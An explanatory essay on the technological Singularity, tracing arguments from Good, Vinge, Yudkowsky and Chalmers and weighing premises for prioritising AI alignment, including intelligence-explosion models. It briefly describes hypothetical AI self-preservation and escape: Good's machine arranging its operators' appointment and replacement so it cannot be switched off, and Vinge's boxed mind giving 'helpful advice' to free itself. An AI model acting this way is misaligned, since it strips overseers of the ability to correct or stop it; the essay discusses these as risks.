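# The Singularity as a priority for humanity, and what is at stake in aligning a higher intelligence with human interests

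## The Singularity and the claim that it comes first

The technological Singularity is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence through technology, together with the break in history that many writers expect to follow. Most discussion of it concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), lists four routes: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" along with its users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Since 1959, a line of writers has argued that managing this arrival is among humanity's most important tasks, because such an intelligence could end disease and scarcity if it served people but could cause human extinction if it did not.

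A superintelligence is an intelligence that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that progress accelerates. The loop can run through software, chip technology or chip production. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes the software loop as having the shortest delays, because it only has to wait for new models to be trained, and the chip production loop as having the longest, because it requires building factories. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct accord with human interests.

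Something has priority, in the sense used here, if the next unit of effort or money should go to it before anything else. An event could be the most important in history and still not have priority, for instance if nobody could affect how it went.

### Three meanings of one word

People often mean different things by "the Singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. His proposals led to the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

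The first school, accelerating change, holds that technological advances speed up further advances, so people who judge the future by their own past underestimate how much will change. Its strong version holds that change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

The second school, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon", concerns the limits of prediction. It argues that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so a future shaped by better minds will be strange in a way that new gadgets are not. The strong version says that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you could not know where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played at its level. That seems too strong even for chess, because a spectator who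 cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still safely predict that it would beat him.

The third is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Suppose that each improvement triggers, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. One improvement then yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in all. If *k* is 0.9, the sum is 10 and the process eventually stops. If *k* is 1.1, the sum has no limit. The fiftieth round alone produces roughly 117 improvements, and growth continues until it meets a physical barrier. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that *k* exceeds 1, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and that the rounds come at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

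The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's Law (the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The strong event-horizon claim implies that nobody can make that forecast, while the strong explosion claim implies that the forecast greatly underestimates the pace of change. Yudkowsky complained that writers kept mashing the schools together into "Singularity paste", but his own institute did this too, to some extent. Its definition, which Nova (2004) copied in *The Singularity Institute*, begins with the creation of smarter-than-human minds and then explains the name by the failure of our model of the future, so it uses one word for both an event and a limit on prediction.

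The case for putting the Singularity first depends on which meaning of the word one picks. If technology follows smooth curves whatever people do, extra effort will change little. If nothing is predictable beyond a certain point, nobody can say which preparations would help. An intelligence explosion leaves more for people to do, because they build the system that starts it. Yudkowsky argues on his website that a mind able to modify itself precisely would tend to keep its original motives, so the goals of the first such mind may determine the future. On the same page he tells readers to forget the word "Singularity", which by then had picked up too many unsavoury associations.

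### Good and the ultraintelligent machine

People worried about machines surpassing their makers before there were computers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gives a timeline that begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who called for war to the death against machines in 1863, and includes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The argument for making the Singularity a priority also requires that it could turn out wonderfully and that people can influence the outcome.

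Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked alongside Turing on German codes during the Second World War, combined those ideas in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a report for IBM on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. Good concluded that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". This call for what is now termed alignment appears in the same few sentences as his description of the explosion.

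Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained how he thought it might happen. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would cost only a little extra. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Medicine would then make major advances every month. Good also foresaw overpopulation once disease had gone, and unemployment once robots worked efficiently. He thought machines with the right motivation could advise on these problems, and that their advice would be needed because machines had caused them. He wanted the United Nations to control the only such machine, sooner or later. His guess for the date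 was 1978.

Good's best-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good then defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, repeats the argument that it could design better machines, and calls it the last invention that man need ever make. He adds that all this holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

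James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI, points out that people who quote the passage nearly always leave out both the opening sentence and the condition. Even MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation just before the condition, although MIRI exists to work on the problem of control. The omissions matter because the opening sentence argues for haste, while the condition makes the value of the whole enterprise depend on control. Good offers no method of control except to ask the machine, which is circular, or close to it, because people would already have to trust the machine before they could safely follow its advice on how to keep it in check.

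According to Barrat, Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine because only better thinking could solve problems such as the nuclear arms race, war and pollution. This is a biographer's interpretation, but it fits the timing of Good's work. The notes reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* say that he gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. Good does not seem to have kept this view. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

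Good had expressed some of this caution long before, in a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes at length. He explained why being able to switch the machine off would not be enough. The machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, see that they were well paid, pick older men who would not mind losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. People therefore had to watch the machine's motives, as they do with politicians. He asked for an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. He also argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the repercussions, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about it. This is a better argument than the one about survival because it does not depend on any date. Good's guess of 1978 failed, as did his forecast that the machine would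 more likely than not appear within the twentieth century, but this argument requires only a small chance of very large consequences.

### From forecast to programme

Vinge gave the event its modern name, though he did not invent the metaphor. He quotes a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann speaking of an "essential singularity" in history. Vinge thought von Neumann still meant ordinary technological progress, which would place von Neumann in the first of Yudkowsky's schools. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. In 1993 he expected it within thirty years and, to be specific, added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

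Vinge was much gloomier than Good. He objected that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He saw human extinction as one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening. He did not think anybody could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also did not think locking the machine up would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

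Vinge still saw reason to act. He wrote that people start the process and are free to set its initial conditions, although, as with an avalanche, it may be hard to tell which nudge is the right one. This provides little basis for a programme, and it is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the event horizon that Yudkowsky attributes to him. If people can know nothing about what lies beyond the horizon, they have no reason to prefer one nudge to another, so Vinge's advice makes sense only if they can predict something about it.

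In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec also defended Good's older argument that humanity needs intelligent machines to survive. He granted that they threaten our existence and asked why anyone should rush towards them. As Muehlhauser quotes him, he answered that we have very little choice, because sooner or later a deadly virus or an asteroid will come, and a more capable culture stands a better chance against it.

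Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned this kind of reasoning into a schedule. He thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the smallest scales, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and that AI was the best way to get past the danger, so AI had to come first. He set 2010 as the project's target date and preferred 2005. He said these were deadlines for beating more destructive technologies, not the most likely dates. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time. Volunteers would develop its core architecture in the open, a commercial industry would grow up around it, and a non-profit Singularity Institute would pay for the prototype and the final stage of the work. He expected governments to interfere and wanted supporters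 ready to oppose regulation, or to evade it if it passed.

In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky defined success as creating at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. Failure was any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System; war with billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure". The seed AI was to improve itself until it could decide what to do next, whereas I. J. Good had wanted people to supply the aim. Yudkowsky emphasised creating such a mind in time, which makes sense only for someone who expects a very intelligent mind to choose well. He later gave up that expectation.

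The Institute was founded in July 2000, and Yudkowsky soon marked much of the plan as obsolete. The Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, reprinted a long passage from the Institute's essay "Why Work Toward the Singularity?", which has a different tone. The essay describes supporters as people who sense that they are living at a critical moment in history and can win a victory for humanity by making the right choices. It is careful about promises. It argues that human intelligence is more than an effective way for apes to get bananas, and compares asking which problems superintelligence would solve to asking Benjamin Franklin to predict the computer from his experiments with electricity. According to the essay, no one can set an upper bound on what superintelligence could solve, but there is a lower bound. If people can see how more or faster human thinking would solve a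 problem, a smarter mind could probably solve it too. That is a reasonable rule for problems that thinking can solve, but it doesn't address whether the smarter mind would want to solve them.

The Institute later made that question central. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, states the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and does not mention a race to set one off. *Intelligence Explosion*, by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), claims that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value and that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. The Institute had begun with a plan to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible, and ended up working on how to survive it. Both positions treat the Singularity as the priority, but they recommend nearly opposite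 things.

In the winter of 2009–10, the magazine GOOD ran a hopeful series on the Singularity for the general public, written by Michael Anissimov and Roko Mijic. The second part, *Why the Fuss About Intelligence?*, explains why they think smarter-than-human intelligence deserves more attention than spaceflight or clean energy. Intelligence let humans take over a four-billion-year-old biosphere in a few tens of thousands of years, so they argue that a second step of that size would likely be the most important event in human history. They suggest that a series of self-improving minds could probably cure all human diseases, harvest the sun's entire energy output and colonise the galaxy at close to the speed of light. They also note that human intelligence has been fatal to a great many other species. These arguments concern how large the event would be, but a claim of priority also requires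 showing that more effort now would make it go better.

For most of this time the audience stayed small. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to enlarge it by applying analytic philosophy to what The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* calls a messy set of ideas from the margins of academic thought. By 2026, heads of AI laboratories and governments were arguing about superintelligence in public, and some of those building it were calling for a slower pace.

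## The argument for priority, premise by premise

The transition is the period in which humans cease to be the most capable minds on Earth. The case for putting it first comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence is feasible and may come soon.
2. It would decide how most other problems turn out.
3. The outcome could be very good or very bad.
4. Effort now can change which of these happens.
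5. The world is making too little effort.

Therefore the transition deserves priority.

Premises 1 to 3 describe an event, and only premises 4 and 5 bear on what anyone should do about it. If either of those two were false, the event would be just as important, but there would be no reason to assign more people to it. Without premise 4, superintelligence would be like the slow brightening of the Sun, which will one day make the Earth uninhabitable but which nobody budgets for. Without premise 5, it would be like next year's harvest. Billions would starve without a harvest, but farmers are already working on it, so nobody asks people in other professions to help.

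The argument needs only a fairly weak version of premise 1. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Lukas Gloor argues that smarter-than-human AI could merit serious concern even if it were a century or more away, because nobody knows how long it will take to work out how to give a machine ethical goals. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in February 2026 that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028*. A date that close supports premise 1 and makes the matter more urgent, but it somewhat weakens premise 4 because it leaves less time for effort to work.

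### What an extra dollar buys

Effective altruists, who try to find out where money and time do the most good, compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much is at stake in a problem, tractability is how far extra effort would reduce it, and neglectedness is how little effort it gets now. In the right units, the three multiply to give the value of an extra dollar:

good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (percentage of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (percentage increase in resources from one extra dollar)

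The last factor is 100 divided by present spending in dollars, so it shrinks as a field gets richer.

An extra $1 million can do as much good against one problem as against another a hundred times larger. Suppose a disease will kill a million people, the world spends $1 billion on it, and 1% more money would prevent 0.1% of the deaths. An extra $1 million raises spending by 0.1%, which prevents 0.01% of the deaths and saves 100 people. Now suppose another hazard will kill 100 million people, the world spends $10 billion on it, and 1% more money would prevent only 0.01% of the deaths. An extra $1 million raises spending by 0.01%, which prevents 0.0001% of the deaths and also saves 100 people. If the world spent only $100 million on the hazard and 1% more money still prevented 0.01% of the deaths, the same $1 million would save 10,000 people.

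For superintelligence, solving 1% of the problem has to mean something like cutting the chance of a bad outcome by a hundredth, say from 10% to 9.9%. Nobody can measure how much money that takes. Because the factors multiply, a thousandfold error in tractability causes a thousandfold error in the final answer.

The formula also shows that premises 4 and 5 fail in different ways. If effort cannot change the outcome, tractability is zero and another dollar does no good, however large the stakes. If many people are already working on the problem, another dollar only does less good, and it might still be well spent if the problem is big enough. "Too little effort" therefore has to mean that the next dollar would do more good here than where it would otherwise go, which could be true even if the present total is large.

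### A priority, the top priority and the only priority

A cause is a priority if the next dollar does more good there than in most places money now goes. It is the top priority if the next dollar does more good there than anywhere else, and the only priority if that stays true however many dollars follow. That last standard is very demanding, because donors tend to fund the best projects first, so later money does less good.

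The best-known public appeal on the subject makes the mildest of these claims. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and hundreds of others. The statement, as quoted in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. "Alongside" means that this is not the only priority, and it hardly suggests that it is the top one. The release's headline went further and described the risk as "on scale with nuclear war", a claim about its size that was not in the statement people signed.

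The statement's wording probably helped it attract signatories. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble, which says that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might overcome this. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter listed pandemic, nuclear and climate scientists among the signatories. They could all sign without giving their own subjects a lower priority.

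Anyone who signed accepted that a terrible outcome is possible and that people can make it less likely. They didn't have to believe in the benefits of superintelligence, or that it would solve other problems, because extinction is bad enough by itself to justify making the risk a priority. The sentence doesn't mention how much effort already goes into reducing the risk, and it calls the priority "global" without naming anyone who should act on it.

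That omission matters because the right answer differs from one actor to another. One person barely changes how crowded a field is by joining it, so someone good at alignment research can reasonably work on it full time, while a gifted epidemiologist can reasonably stay in epidemiology. A philanthropist with billions does make a field more crowded, and may run out of good projects and have to look elsewhere. A state has to keep running its hospitals and courts. But it can also pass laws and sign treaties, which no donor can do, and some of these would cost very little, so a budget is a poor guide to how seriously a government takes the matter. Gloor addressed his essay to altruists, who can accept it without thinking that the finance ministry should reorganise itself around AI.

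### Intelligence as the master lever

The possibility that superintelligence might kill everyone is reason enough to work on it, whatever it might do for the poor or the sick. Premise 2 supports the bolder claim that the transition to superintelligence may be the top priority. If superintelligence would determine how poverty, disease and war turn out, it would eventually affect those problems far more than the people working on them directly.

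In their articles for GOOD, Anissimov and Mijic argued for this by comparing humans with other animals. They note that no chimpanzee has won a Nobel Prize in physics and no dog runs a major corporation. They count every useful mental skill as intelligence, including language and social skill, and credit it with skyscrapers, economies and nuclear weapons. Researchers may build a mind this century that surpasses humans as humans surpass chimpanzees. They argue that such a mind could help with involuntary death, disease and ageing, poverty and inequality, war and environmental damage. They accept that it might not solve all of these problems, but bet that it could do much better than people are doing.

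Gloor reaches a similar conclusion by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It follows almost immediately that the most intelligent agents are the most likely to shape the future. The drawback of this definition is that nobody can tell from a machine's exam results whether it is intelligent. A system that proved every open conjecture in mathematics but could achieve nothing outside mathematics would count as having little intelligence.

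The Singularity Institute's essay "Why Work Toward the Singularity?", which the LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* page lists among Yudkowsky's writings, starts from the problems instead. It argues that, at minimum, a smarter mind could probably solve any problem that more or faster human thinking would solve, a claim anyone can test one problem at a time. In a passage reprinted by the Technology Liberation Front, Yudkowsky adds that the smarter mind might use a method nobody had considered, or solve the problem as a special case of a more general challenge.

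Designing a better battery passes this test easily, since a thousand more good chemists, or the same chemists with a century to think, would very likely manage it. Curing a disease passes in part, because more thought would produce better candidate drugs, but researchers would still have to wait to see how they work in patients. It is harder to say whether a dispute between two countries over sharing a river passes, because a lack of thought may not be what keeps them from agreeing. The test picks out problems that are held back by a shortage of thinking, and how much premise 2 covers depends on how many problems are like the battery.

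The test also provides no dates. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) replies to people who argue that we should let known risks such as climate change get worse for now in order to develop a superintelligence that will solve them. It finds insufficient reason to believe that we are close enough to a system that can solve major human problems. Premise 2 could be entirely true and still not justify that gamble, because climate change would still do its damage if the superintelligence came too late.

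### Brains and culture

One objection to the comparison with chimpanzees is that humans owe their success mainly to culture, the know-how that people learn from one another and build up over generations, and much less to individual intelligence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known defender of this view. A person alone in a forest who had never learned from others about fire, plants or tools would not obviously do better than a chimpanzee.

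The dates support this view. Anissimov and Mijic place the rapid rise of humans 12,000 years ago, around the beginning of farming, but human brains didn't change substantially then. Yudkowsky himself writes that the upper bound on intelligence has held for the last few tens of thousands of years. Over that time, people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons. So most of the growth in human power came while individual intelligence stayed roughly the same.

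Gloor's illustration has the same problem. He imagines a scale of intelligence with rats at 100, chimpanzees at 350, the village idiot at 400, average humans at 500 and Einstein at 750. He means the numbers only to help readers picture a gradient. Taken literally, though, they put Einstein further above the average person than the average person is above a chimpanzee, yet Einstein did not gain the kind of power over other people that humans have over chimpanzees. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding refers readers to a long critique of Gloor's essay and to a piece that calls the analogy between chimps, humans and AI "deceptive".

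But a machine can start with human culture, which chimpanzees lack, because AI companies train their systems on an enormous amount of what people have written. These systems may also add to that culture faster than people do. Gloor points out that people can copy and edit software. He imagines emulations of the most productive AI researchers, meaning exact copies of how their brains compute. A hundred copies of each, working as one team, could do years of research in weeks or even days. If he is right, machines would become powerful through culture, and the objection supports premise 2.

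This reply is strongest for knowledge that people have written down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that much of what organisations know is tacit. They add that gaining new knowledge in medicine or economic policy will probably require experiments on people. A hundred copies of a brilliant researcher would still have to wait for the results, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no society is likely to let such experiments grow as fast as an AI developer might like.

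### Intelligence, power and the speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that power, the ability to modify one's environment, matters rather than intelligence. People have always gained power through tools, and in this sense modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent than those people.

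Chess is an awkward case for this view, as they acknowledge, because a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its moves. They attribute this to the machine's speed and expect few real-world tasks to be similar. They make two predictions that could prove them wrong. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The second is that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They set a high bar for persuasion, and give little weight to an experiment in which acting against self-interest meant giving up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

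Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied that evolution never selected humans for accuracy in forecasting contests, so they are unlikely to be anywhere near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had never taken biology to be the limit, since better polls and tools also improve human forecasters. That's fair, but the prediction is testable only as long as the tools stay simple. A human team that may copy the forecasts of the best AI available can never lose to it, and may be contributing as little as the human in the chess example.

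Their better-known argument is that AI will change the economy slowly. A new model has little effect until somebody builds a product on it, people learn to use the product, and firms and laws change to suit it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan said that the last of these stages takes decades and had not really started even in software engineering. He gave the example of electricity. Factory owners who only replaced their steam engines with electric generators gained little. The benefits took 40 years because owners had to discover that they could rearrange the factory around the assembly line, and to hire and train people differently.

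Counting users can hide how slow adoption is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but mostly so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are two years old, but there is still a gap between trying a tool and working with it. Hospitals have other reasons to adopt AI slowly. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of the signals it used was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. Even a hospital that adopts AI eagerly may not replace anyone with it. About a decade ago, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Ethan Zuckerman reports in Prospect that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, primarily in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists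 than it did when Hinton said this.

If all this is right, nobody should expect AI to transform the world in a year or two. But premise 2 has no deadline. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk suggested to Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity seems pretty abnormal even if it takes decades. Electricity changed the outcome of many other problems. Slow adoption weakens the case for urgency much more than it weakens the claim that AI will shape everything else. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer from gradual impacts that AI will be continuous with past technology, since the impacts may be gradual only at first.

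Recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, would end gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as this. That is a large exception, since many of the people who accept premise 2 expect exactly that discontinuity. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes one from August 2026 that offers early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

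Misuse is a more immediate problem for the argument from slow adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson called the original essay one of the best and wisest things he had read about AI, and then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He accepted its account of jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that their case on misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and had never rested on slow adoption. They agree that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything. Slow adoption would therefore delay a cure but not an attack, and some of the harm from AI may come decades before most of the good.

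Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They want rewards for people who report security flaws, help for schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot defend themselves, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. They expect restrictions on models to provide a few months' delay at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They disagree strongly with Yudkowsky about where effort should go, but they are, if anything, more confident than he is that effort makes a difference. They write that the long causal chain between an AI capability and its effects gives people many places to intervene, which supports premise 4 even though they reject most of the worldview associated with it.

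### When people know the answer and still disagree

Some problems persist because solving them would require somebody to give something up. Two governments at war may both know that any settlement would do less harm than another year of fighting, and still hold out for better terms. Air traffic control, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are plain. These problems fail the lower-bound test because people have already done the thinking, and more of it would not obviously help. More thinking can even make a contest more wasteful. Narayanan and Kapoor find that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that productivity gains from AI feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many motions, the judge has twice as much to read and neither side is better off.

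A defender of premise 2 can answer that many conflicts involve ignorance as well. Two states may both want to disarm but hold back only because neither can check what the other is doing, and a better method of inspection would let them sign an agreement. Greater wealth would also make it easier to compensate people who lose from a reform. This answer works well where both sides would gain from a deal they cannot yet find or trust, but not where one side simply wants what the other has.

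In such a conflict, superintelligence could still determine the result by letting one side win. Conflicts of interest are therefore a strong objection to the hopeful claim that superintelligence would solve problems, but they barely affect Premise 2, the weaker claim that it would determine how problems turn out. Altman raised the worry himself in his February 2026 speech, where he asked how to think about a superintelligence aligned with an authoritarian government and said that nobody should accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer".

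This also affects when people need to act. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the coming challenges but not all of them, partly because some will arrive before it does. Agreements to share power can't be left to it either, because they are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins. Rivals all have a reason to sign such an agreement while they don't know which of them will be ahead, but whoever gets ahead will have much less reason to sign.

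## Whether far greater intelligence is coming, and how fast

Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good doesn't show that anyone can build the first such machine. Each improvement might also be smaller than the last, and the process could then stop, as it does when Yudkowsky's *k* is below 1.

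### Chalmers's version

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to fill both gaps. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises, each of which holds only if no "defeater", such as a nuclear war, gets in the way:

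1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that AI++ will arrive too, unless a defeater stops it. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades, so the Singularity he defends is slower than the one most people have in mind.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. A critic can reply that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated to copy. The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulated brain might not have a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection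 by judging intelligence purely on behaviour, since a machine that produced superintelligent plans would change the world whether or not it was conscious.

The second premise depends on whether the first human-level machine is built by a method that people can improve to make a more intelligent one. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more faithfully wouldn't produce a more intelligent one either. Machine learning is different because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers listed machine learning in 2010 as one of several possible routes, and it's the route AI companies have taken.

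The third premise rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each designer builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After a hundred rounds, intelligence has grown nearly 14,000-fold. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the whole series adds only about 21%. These percentages depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers admits that an opponent can always find a scale, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which the thesis fails, so he asks for one that fits our ordinary sense of how much cleverer one mind is than another.

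Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers regarded the thesis as the most promising target for critics. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries on his paper and confessed to "a mild disappointment" that none of them had focused on the thesis.

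He also shows that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence, only one ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of that same ability. That ability would then explode, along with any others that improve with it. This makes the argument easier to test, but it raises the possibility that machines could become extremely good at programming and not much better at other things, such as making peace.

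A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or the machines might prefer not to create successors. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were more likely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government probably wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because another country would then build it first. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

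### When AI does the research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to measure how quickly returns diminish, which Chalmers did not attempt. They imagine that AI systems can do all the work of AI research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed, so that only better software can speed up progress.

Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the second requires six papers and takes the pair three months. The third requires eighteen and takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress is slowing. If each doubling instead requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second requires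 three papers and takes a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the model predicts infinite progress eight months from the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the number of papers required grows by more or less than a factor of two with each doubling.

Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, *r*, which is how many times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Take *r* = 0.7. One software doubling then requires 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies the total by 2^1.43, or 2.69. Since the total grows by that factor each time, each software doubling requires 2.69 times as much new work as the last. Twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it, so it takes 2.69 ÷ 2 = 1.35 times as long. In general:

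time for the next doubling ÷ time for this one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

With *r* = 1.2, the answer is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days when *r* is 0.7, and about 27, 24, 21 and 19 days when *r* is 1.2. After six months the software has improved less than 16-fold in the first case and about 500-fold in the second. Eth and Davidson point out that progress is quick even when *r* is 0.7, with roughly a 30-fold improvement in the first year. They think this may be comparable with the yearly progress of leading systems when they wrote. The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a day. In practice they would sometimes duplicate one another's work, which would bring both cases closer to steady exponential growth.

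Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Figures from the research group Epoch give 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Eth and Davidson then adjust upwards for kinds of progress these figures miss, and guess that *r* for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4.

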